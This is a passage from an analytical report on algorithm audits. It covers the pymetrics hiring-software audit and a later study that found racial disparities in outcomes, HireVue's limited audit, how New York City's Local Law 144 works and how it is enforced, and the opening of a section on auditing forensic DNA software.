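The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, takes the objection further. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the group's position that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. On this view, no test result could justify police use. The objection is strongest against cameras that scan everyone in a public place, since almost all of those people are not suspected of anything. It is weaker against a single search to identify a suspect in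 a serious crime, or to identify someone found dead, which the Home Office gives as another use of the database.

The Home Office defends scanning crowds by citing 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but without a comparison area it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. Such arrests count in favour of the technology, but a moral audit would have to weigh them against the effect on everyone else who walked past, and against other ways of finding the same suspects.

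The planned law goes some way towards this by requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Proportionality depends on how serious the crime is and how many other people the cameras scan, and error rates don't measure either.

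## The hiring vendor pymetrics: a passed audit and later outcomes

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face software because any customer could use it online. Hiring software is harder to test from outside because vendors sell it to employers, and researchers rarely get to use it. The vendor pymetrics was unusual in giving outside researchers access twice. In 2020 it paid academics to inspect its code, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that it had passed. It later gave records of about 4.2 million job applications to a different team, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues. They found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that in dozens of positions its models had recommended Black or Asian applicants at rates low enough to raise a question of discrimination under US guidelines.

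### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 short online games (16 for some jobs) that pymetrics had based on psychological experiments. The games had no winners or losers, and the software recorded how each person played. One game used balloons to measure willingness to take risks.

For each job model, the employer had 50 to 100 of its best performers in that job play the games. A pymetrics data scientist compared their results with those of a sample from pymetrics's database, chosen to resemble the likely applicants. The model used 64 measurements of each player to distinguish the top performers from the sample, and applicants who played like the top performers got high scores. The software typically marked the bottom 50% of scores "not recommended", the next 20% "recommended" and the top 30% "highly recommended", though employers could choose other cut-offs.

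Before release, the data scientist tested the model on the bias group, a separate set of players who had stated their sex and race. This set usually had more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each group that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) recognises. The test was meant to prevent adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. The model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 with the cut-off at both the 50th and the 70th percentile.

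If a model failed, the data scientist looked for another combination of measurements. Suppose a model selects 55% of the white players in the bias group and 40% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.73. Without one measurement of risk-taking, it might select 54% and 45%, a ratio of 0.83, and predict slightly less well. Only the second model could go to the employer. If no version passed, pymetrics asked the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or released nothing.

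Pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car before anyone drives it. The comparison fits the company's own procedure well, including the weakness that the people in the test are not those affected later.

### The terms of the audit

The auditors were four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston. They signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020 that fixed the scope of the audit, and did the work that summer. Within that scope they investigated five questions, which they did not reveal to the company in advance:

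1. Does the code correctly apply the four-fifths rule to men, women and five racial or ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could an employer supply corrupted data that gets an unfair model past the tests?
4. Do safeguards stop staff from releasing an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose?
5. Do assumptions about preparing the data make the tests misleading?

The auditors had agreed with pymetrics beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's choice of groups, and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. Pymetrics was interested in combinations, but regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard could have led to a legal dispute. The auditors did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They also left out models customised for particular clients and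 pymetrics's annual retests of models already in use.

The auditors had much better access than an outside auditor would. They got the source code, internal manuals and the working files for seven models that pymetrics had built for clients. Pymetrics drew five of these at random from the previous six months and added a sixth because the client had wanted extensive changes to the bias tests. Only the seventh came with its data, so it was the only one the auditors could fully test. They watched an employee build and release a model to check that the code matched what pymetrics used. Beyond that, they assumed the company had acted in good faith.

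Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research grant to Northeastern University, whose contract set the price at $104,465. The last third was due within 30 days of the project's completion date, so pymetrics could have had a chance to see the findings before paying it. According to Wilson and colleagues, however, pymetrics had paid in full before they delivered the findings.

The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics and could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They put the contract and budget online, as Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* shows, and wrote the final report without pymetrics. The later conference paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. According to a note in the paper, those four did not write or alter the methods or results. These were strong safeguards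 for the audit's findings, but they did less to protect its scope, which the auditors had to agree on with pymetrics.

### What passed

Wilson and colleagues found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then posed as a dishonest employer and gave the software manipulated data about the employer's best employees. They never got an unfair model past the tests, because the software either failed to find a model that passed or found a fair one despite the bad data.

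The software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection, since two people would have to collude to release an unfair model on purpose.

Their fifth question led the auditors to examine how the software handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups also played differently, so filling gaps this way might have hidden a disparity. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and repeated the bias test. The results hardly changed, and the model still met the rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

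In their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to its limits. One limit that turned out to be especially important was that the auditors could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Its members had applied for other jobs and had chosen to answer questions about their race and sex. The auditors were partly reassured because pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any models that failed, but they had not audited the retests and were relying on the company's word.

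### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues had the recommendations that real applicants received, which the auditors lacked. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings. The researchers counted any score below 0.5 as "not recommended" and treated it as a rejection, because a position received about 2,400 applications on average and few employers could review them all.

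Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each position.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
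|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62% figure is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. The affected positions attracted many applicants, so about a tenth of positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

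Bommasani and colleagues also examined combinations of race and sex, which the earlier audit had left out. Of all applications by Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Splitting applicants by both race and sex creates more groups to compare, so the highest selection rate tends to rise and the test becomes harder to pass. Even so, the audit's agreed scope seems to have left out people who had particular reason to want an audit.

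### Ruling out chance

Because the ratio is unstable in small groups, Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They used this formula, where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined:

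z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A gap in selection rates counted only if z was at least 1.96. If an employer selects 70 of 100 people from one group and 50 of 100 from another, z is 2.89, so the gap counts. If it selects 7 of 10 and 5 of 10, the impact ratio is still 0.71, but z is only 0.91.

With hundreds of positions, this test will flag some by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. This reduced the number flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The formula still makes chance gaps look slightly more significant than they are, because the comparison group in each position is whichever group happened to do best. But chance would not explain why far more positions disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants than disadvantaged white applicants.

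Missing data are a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the total harm because they could not count these applicants and had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

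The figures also cover an older product that used games, and they end in 2022, when another company acquired pymetrics. They therefore provide little evidence about newer tools that read résumés. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country. For jobs elsewhere, the four-fifths rule is a useful benchmark but may have no legal force.

### How a total can hide a gap

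A simple example shows how a vendor can meet the rule overall while failing it in every job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Second job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Someone from group A who wants the first job gains nothing from the second employer's preference for group A. If the first job is in finance and the second in a warehouse, the groups could differ seriously in pay even though their totals are equal.

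In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives an example of finance and warehouse jobs and says the researchers found roughly this pattern. The published figures suggest less symmetry, as only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Most of the concealment probably came from combining the affected positions with many others where the gap was small.

Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported pooled results and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny. Their arithmetic may have been correct, but pooled results describe the vendor's whole business, while an applicant is rejected for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position. They also note that New York City's guidance on legally required bias audits appears to call for pooled data.

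### Why both studies can be right

| | Audit in 2020 | Study published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose results | Players in the bias group | People applying for real jobs |
| When | Before a model's release | After release, 2018 to 2022 |
| How much | Code for seven models, data for one | Scores for 1,746 positions |
| How pymetrics built the models | Examined | Not examined |
| Whether the games predict job performance | Not examined | Not examined |

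A model that selected 54% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group might select 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants at one bank, because those applicants have different backgrounds from the players in the database. The ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.75. The bank's applicants would then face adverse impact even though the code worked as Wilson and colleagues had confirmed.

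This is the most likely explanation for the difference, but not the only one. Some of the models may have been customised, and others may date from before or after the audit. It is also unclear what happened to the retests that had reassured the auditors. They may have failed to detect these gaps, or detected them only after many people had been rejected. The obvious way to find out would have been to audit the retests.

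Bana's guess about the cause is that the way people play acts as a proxy for race. A friend pointed out to her that risk looks very different to someone living in poverty. The employees used to train the models may also lack diversity. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for any of this.

If an employer's hiring test has adverse impact, its legality depends largely on whether the test identifies people who will do the job well and whether a fairer test would work equally well. Neither team could judge these questions. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation of pymetrics's own validation studies and urged the company to publish them. The same evidence would matter in a moral audit, because an applicant rejected over a balloon game is owed some reason to think the game is relevant to the job.

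There is no public sign that the findings changed the product. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start fixing problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper mentions none. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

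### Rejection by every employer

The four-fifths rule compares groups, so a vendor could satisfy it in every position and still reject the same individuals repeatedly. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against someone in every application they made during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model got one evaluation when they might reasonably have expected two. Few people applied to two such companies. More often, the companies used different models that relied on the same games and tended to produce the same result.

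Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline based on the actual rejection rate for each position, and rejection from every position was more common than this baseline predicted for every number of applications. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21, or 4%, were rejected for all of them. This group is small because 84% of applicants applied just once through pymetrics, but many people outside it may have been assessed by similar software from other vendors.

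Some of this agreement could be legitimate. Weak candidates will fail repeatedly even when employers judge them separately, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, and found that rejections were close to independent. This comparison offers limited support because the experimenters designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, so their rejections would probably overlap more under any system.

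A simulation suggests that applicants can reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere by applying to more positions. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. People had to apply to 25 positions like those they might realistically consider before their chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

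### The narrower audit of HireVue

The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which drew accusations of misrepresentation, shows that a much more limited review can also be called an audit. HireVue's software scored recorded interviews and games for qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

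ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made tests for people early in their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing candidates, and reviewed documents. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test the models directly. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which fixes the company had made.

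The interviews led to one specific finding, that HireVue's software sent videos from different ethnic groups to human scorers at different rates. It sent about 5% of videos overall, and the rates differed largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by having the algorithm score those answers too, but ORCAA does not say whether the candidates who lost human review were better off.

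ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, and wrote that the one chosen was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) called it "a representative use case" and quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The non-disclosure agreement made the two accounts harder to compare. In *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates took, and that the company had not limited ORCAA's access. Both statements may be true, but the press release should have included ORCAA's caveat.

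HireVue publicised its decision to stop analysing candidates' faces on the same day. The change had begun before ORCAA started work, so the audit did not cause it. The privacy group EPIC (2021) pointed out that it had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the software a year earlier, while HireVue said that better language analysis had made the visual data unnecessary.

Pymetrics had paid for a far more thorough audit, but public descriptions of it also left out an important qualification. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli said the company had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests did not produce a disparate impact by race or gender. The team had confirmed that pymetrics checked for such an impact before releasing a model, but had not examined what happened to the people who then applied.

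## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Pymetrics volunteered for its 2020 audit, but New York City has since made audits of some hiring software compulsory. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city council passed the law, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also lets employers decide whether it covers them, which has made it hard to enforce and study.

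### What employers have to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about people seeking a job or promotion. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

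Suppose three employers buy the same software for scoring résumés, and none of them lets the score overrule other evidence:

| Employer | Weight of the score | Weight of other criteria | Covered by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | None | Yes |
| B | 40% | Interview 30%, experience 30% | Yes |
| C | 40% | Interview 40%, experience 20% | No |

Employer C is exempt because the interview counts for as much as the score. Few applicants could find out how an employer weighs its criteria, and many employers probably never write the weights down, so a company can easily describe its process in a way that avoids an audit. Canada's directive is much broader because it covers software that contributes to a decision, even if an officer makes the decision.

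An employer with a covered tool has four duties:

1. **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The auditor cannot have helped to build or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, though one of them normally pays for the audit.
2. **Publication.** The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the impact ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose race or sex is unknown, the source of the data and the date the employer started using the tool.
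3. **Notice.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city about it and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough.
4. **Renewal.** The employer needs a new audit every year for as long as it uses the tool.

The notice must also explain how to request another selection process, if one is available. But under DCWP's rule, employers don't have to provide one, so most applicants can be sure of avoiding the software only if they don't apply.

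The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but note that the law does not specify whether violations accrue per tool, per job or per applicant.

### A result with no pass mark

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law requires more than the pymetrics audit, which left out the combinations. If a tool scores applicants but does not select any, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

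DCWP's rule gives the example of an imaginary employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 75% score above the median, compared with 25% of the 12 Asian women. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The employer complies with Local Law 144 by publishing this figure. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's official answers to common questions, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result.

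One reason not to set a pass mark is that it would sometimes fail a tool because of a chance result in a small group. The ratio of 0.33, for example, rests on three Asian women out of twelve. Another reason is that other laws also prohibit discrimination, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Without a pass mark, the law relies on applicants to avoid employers with bad results, or on a discrimination regulator to notice those results, and on employers to choose fairer tools to prevent either outcome.

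Employers have a reason to publish nothing, because a ratio of 0.33 on a company's own website is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines. Lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the audit law is less risky than obeying it.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices on employers' websites, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time had posted 14 audits and 12 notices.

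Most of these employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may be different for, say, warehouse or restaurant jobs. The researchers also drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which would tend to make the count too high.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the study cannot support this. An employer without a public audit might:

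- use no covered tool
- not have heard of the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- be waiting for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen to keep private
- have sent its notice by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere the students did not find

When an employer has posted no audit, the public cannot tell whether it is acting lawfully because it uses no covered tool, or breaking the law by using one and keeping the audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a public audit does not establish a breach. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that do not, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

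The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Even public audits were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the audits they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. If trained students who knew what to look for had this much trouble, the law can't be giving many job seekers an informed choice.

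### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from these early audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They suspected that employers were withholding unfavorable results. In a companion study, people who worked for auditing firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it might have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

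*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger collection, with 116 audits from 44 reports. The research team, which included ACLU staff, spent hundreds of hours finding every audit it could from July 2023 to early November 2024. DCWP keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

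This finding seems to contradict the earlier one because the two studies counted different things. A complete audit has 23 ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier study, and the low ones were scattered at random, about 40% of complete audits would contain at least one.

For the same reason, the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. The law doesn't require a statistical significance test, and some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing them by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of applicants who were not white did much worse than a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

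Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless figures, but Wright and colleagues found that the exclusion removed 20% of the ratios in their sample, mostly for Indigenous groups. Applicants from those groups may never learn how the software treats them.

A more basic problem is the source of the data. Auditors are supposed to use records of real applicants, but if there are too few for a statistically meaningful audit, they can use "test data" instead. DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports, including some in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should give every group roughly the same result whatever the real tool does, so such an audit contains no evidence about the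 tool, even though it might satisfy the city's rules.

Audits based on real applicants can also reveal little about the employer that posts them. The rules let auditors combine data from several employers, even for different types of job. This can hide a disparity in a particular position, as the pymetrics records showed. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits of HireVue tools posted by companies including JetBlue and Pfizer, and thought the results probably came from the same analysis. Someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the data comes from JetBlue's applicants.

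The use of the median for scoring tools creates another gap, because employers rarely advance exactly half their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the interview rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

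Despite these weaknesses, some companies made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no standard for passing, so the auditor must have used its own. Such claims are close to audit washing, even if everyone involved believed them.

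### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to guess them. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported that some of this information was missing. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let a be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate then lies between two bounds:

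- lowest possible rate = s / (a + x)
- highest possible rate = (s + x) / (a + x)

The lowest and highest possible rates both assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to the group being measured. The lowest assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the highest that it selected them all. If the tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to the group, and the group of another 100 applicants is unknown, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 50 / 200 = 25% to 150 / 200 = 75%. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the published impact ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.42.

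In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 on these assumptions. But it is very unlikely that everyone who skips the question belongs to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages describe how many ratios might be below 0.8, not how many are.

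An auditor could narrow the range considerably, because the employer knows which applicants of unknown race the tool selected. Suppose it selected 45 of these 100 applicants and rejected 55. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all 55 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones belonged to it (50 / 155 = 32%), and highest if only the 45 selected applicants did (95 / 145 = 66%). Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish selection rates for applicants of unknown group, which the law does not require but which would cost employers almost nothing.

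### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the report, which called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

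Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells audits under the law and conducted some of those that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. They report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several. Still, differences of opinion are unlikely to explain the whole gap between one and 17, because DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

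DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the ACLU, so it was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. It could not have caught employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

For those, DCWP relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Complaints were also very rare, as an applicant who has received no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

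DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because neither its complaints line nor its review of 32 companies was likely to produce such evidence. The second is more reasonable. The city gave DCWP a technical law to enforce, with no register of covered tools, and investigating how each of thousands of employers weighs a score would be expensive.

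DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it resisted proposals to find out why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those proposals would have done the most to reveal employers that had posted nothing. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

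Another of the Comptroller's audits, of the city's own use of AI, suggests some caution about promises to improve. City & State (2026) reported that an August follow-up found the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 by April 2026. The city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and started assessing the risks of its tools. But some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city still depended on agencies to report which tools they used. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told Route Fifty that the office was reviewing the new report. DCWP may do better with its own list, though it has promised to get technical help from that same office.

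The Comptroller followed up, which most of the algorithm auditors described so far had no means of doing. But like most government auditors, the Comptroller could not force DCWP to accept the recommendations.

### Enforcement under a new commissioner

Since January 2026, DCWP has had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the city has since given the agency more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. These additions partly address the agency's complaint about resources.

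Hiring software does not seem to have been an early priority. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described the cases in April, and they concerned matters such as hidden fees, pay for delivery workers and employment agencies that charged illegal fees. One of these agencies received a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties, so DCWP can pursue employment cases when it chooses to.

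Its attention seems to be moving towards algorithms. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech on AI. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in warning clients about new risks, but an employer that makes such a list will at least have to consider whether the law covers each tool.

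### Whether hiring became fairer

The law has changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had avoided such software altogether, even without enforcement. Applicants gain from this only if whatever replaces the software treats them more fairly. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so outsiders cannot compare the recruiters with the software.

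The published audits are a poor guide to trends. Gerchick and colleagues had a 2023 audit in 25 cases but found a 2024 audit for only 13 of them. Some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether the tool had changed. A rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could reflect a fairer tool, a different mix of employers, or more applicants declining to state their race.

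Wright and colleagues concluded that null compliance makes it impossible for researchers to know whether the law reduces discrimination or increases it. They were writing five months after enforcement began, but time alone does not remove this obstacle. If the employers with the worst results do not publish them, the average published ratio can improve even though hiring has not changed.

A central register would help. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to the regulator before using the tool. The city could also require employers to register the tools they consider exempt and give their reasons. This would give DCWP a list to check and researchers a total to measure against. Researchers would also need selection rates from before the law, or from similar employers elsewhere, to find out whether hiring became fairer.

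New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including the hiring tools covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. Applicants whom the software rejected never became employees, so researchers will need to look beyond employees to learn what happened to them.

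## Forensic DNA software: meeting an audit standard without serving its purpose

An employer in New York can comply with Local Law 144 by posting an audit that reveals little about bias. Crime laboratories can similarly meet a technical standard for DNA software without serving its purpose, and the software's results may help to convict someone. US laboratories use this software to judge how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. They have to test it before using it on real cases, and since 2020 a national standard has set out what the tests should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, found that five test reports from four laboratories could all count as meeting the standard. However, none of the laboratories had used the errors from its tests to decide which kinds of DNA sample the software should not handle, which was a large part of the standard's purpose.

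### From a mixed sample to a number in court

A swab from a gun or a door handle often picks up DNA from several people, sometimes in tiny or damaged amounts. Probabilistic genotyping software models how such a mixture could have arisen. It compares an explanation in which the suspect contributed with one in which an unknown person did so instead, and gives the court a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the same results if the suspect did not

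A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar et al., 2019) reports that New York City's laboratory described ratios of 1 to 10 as "limited" support, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

The ratio is not the probability that the DNA came from the suspect. Suppose that, before the test, 10,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA. The odds that it came from someone else would be 10,000 to 1. A ratio of 1,000 would reduce those odds to 10 to 1, so the DNA would still probably be someone else's.

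The result also depends on the analyst, who usually has to tell the software how many people contributed DNA to the sample. Each person has at most two genetic variants at each location tested, so five people can show up to ten. If they share variants, they may show only eight and look like four people. Judge William Orrick's 2019 ruling in *United States v. Williams* describes a laboratory that, because of this sharing, undercounted every five-person mixture it tested.

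Errors are hard for a defendant to spot because nobody knows for certain who contributed to a crime-scene sample, so the ratio can't be checked against a correct answer. Developers often treat their code as a trade secret, few defendants can pay for their own tests, and laboratories seldom publish the results of theirs. NIST, the US standards institute, concluded in a 2021 draft review that too little data was public to assess the reliability of these methods independently.

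### What the standard was meant to secure

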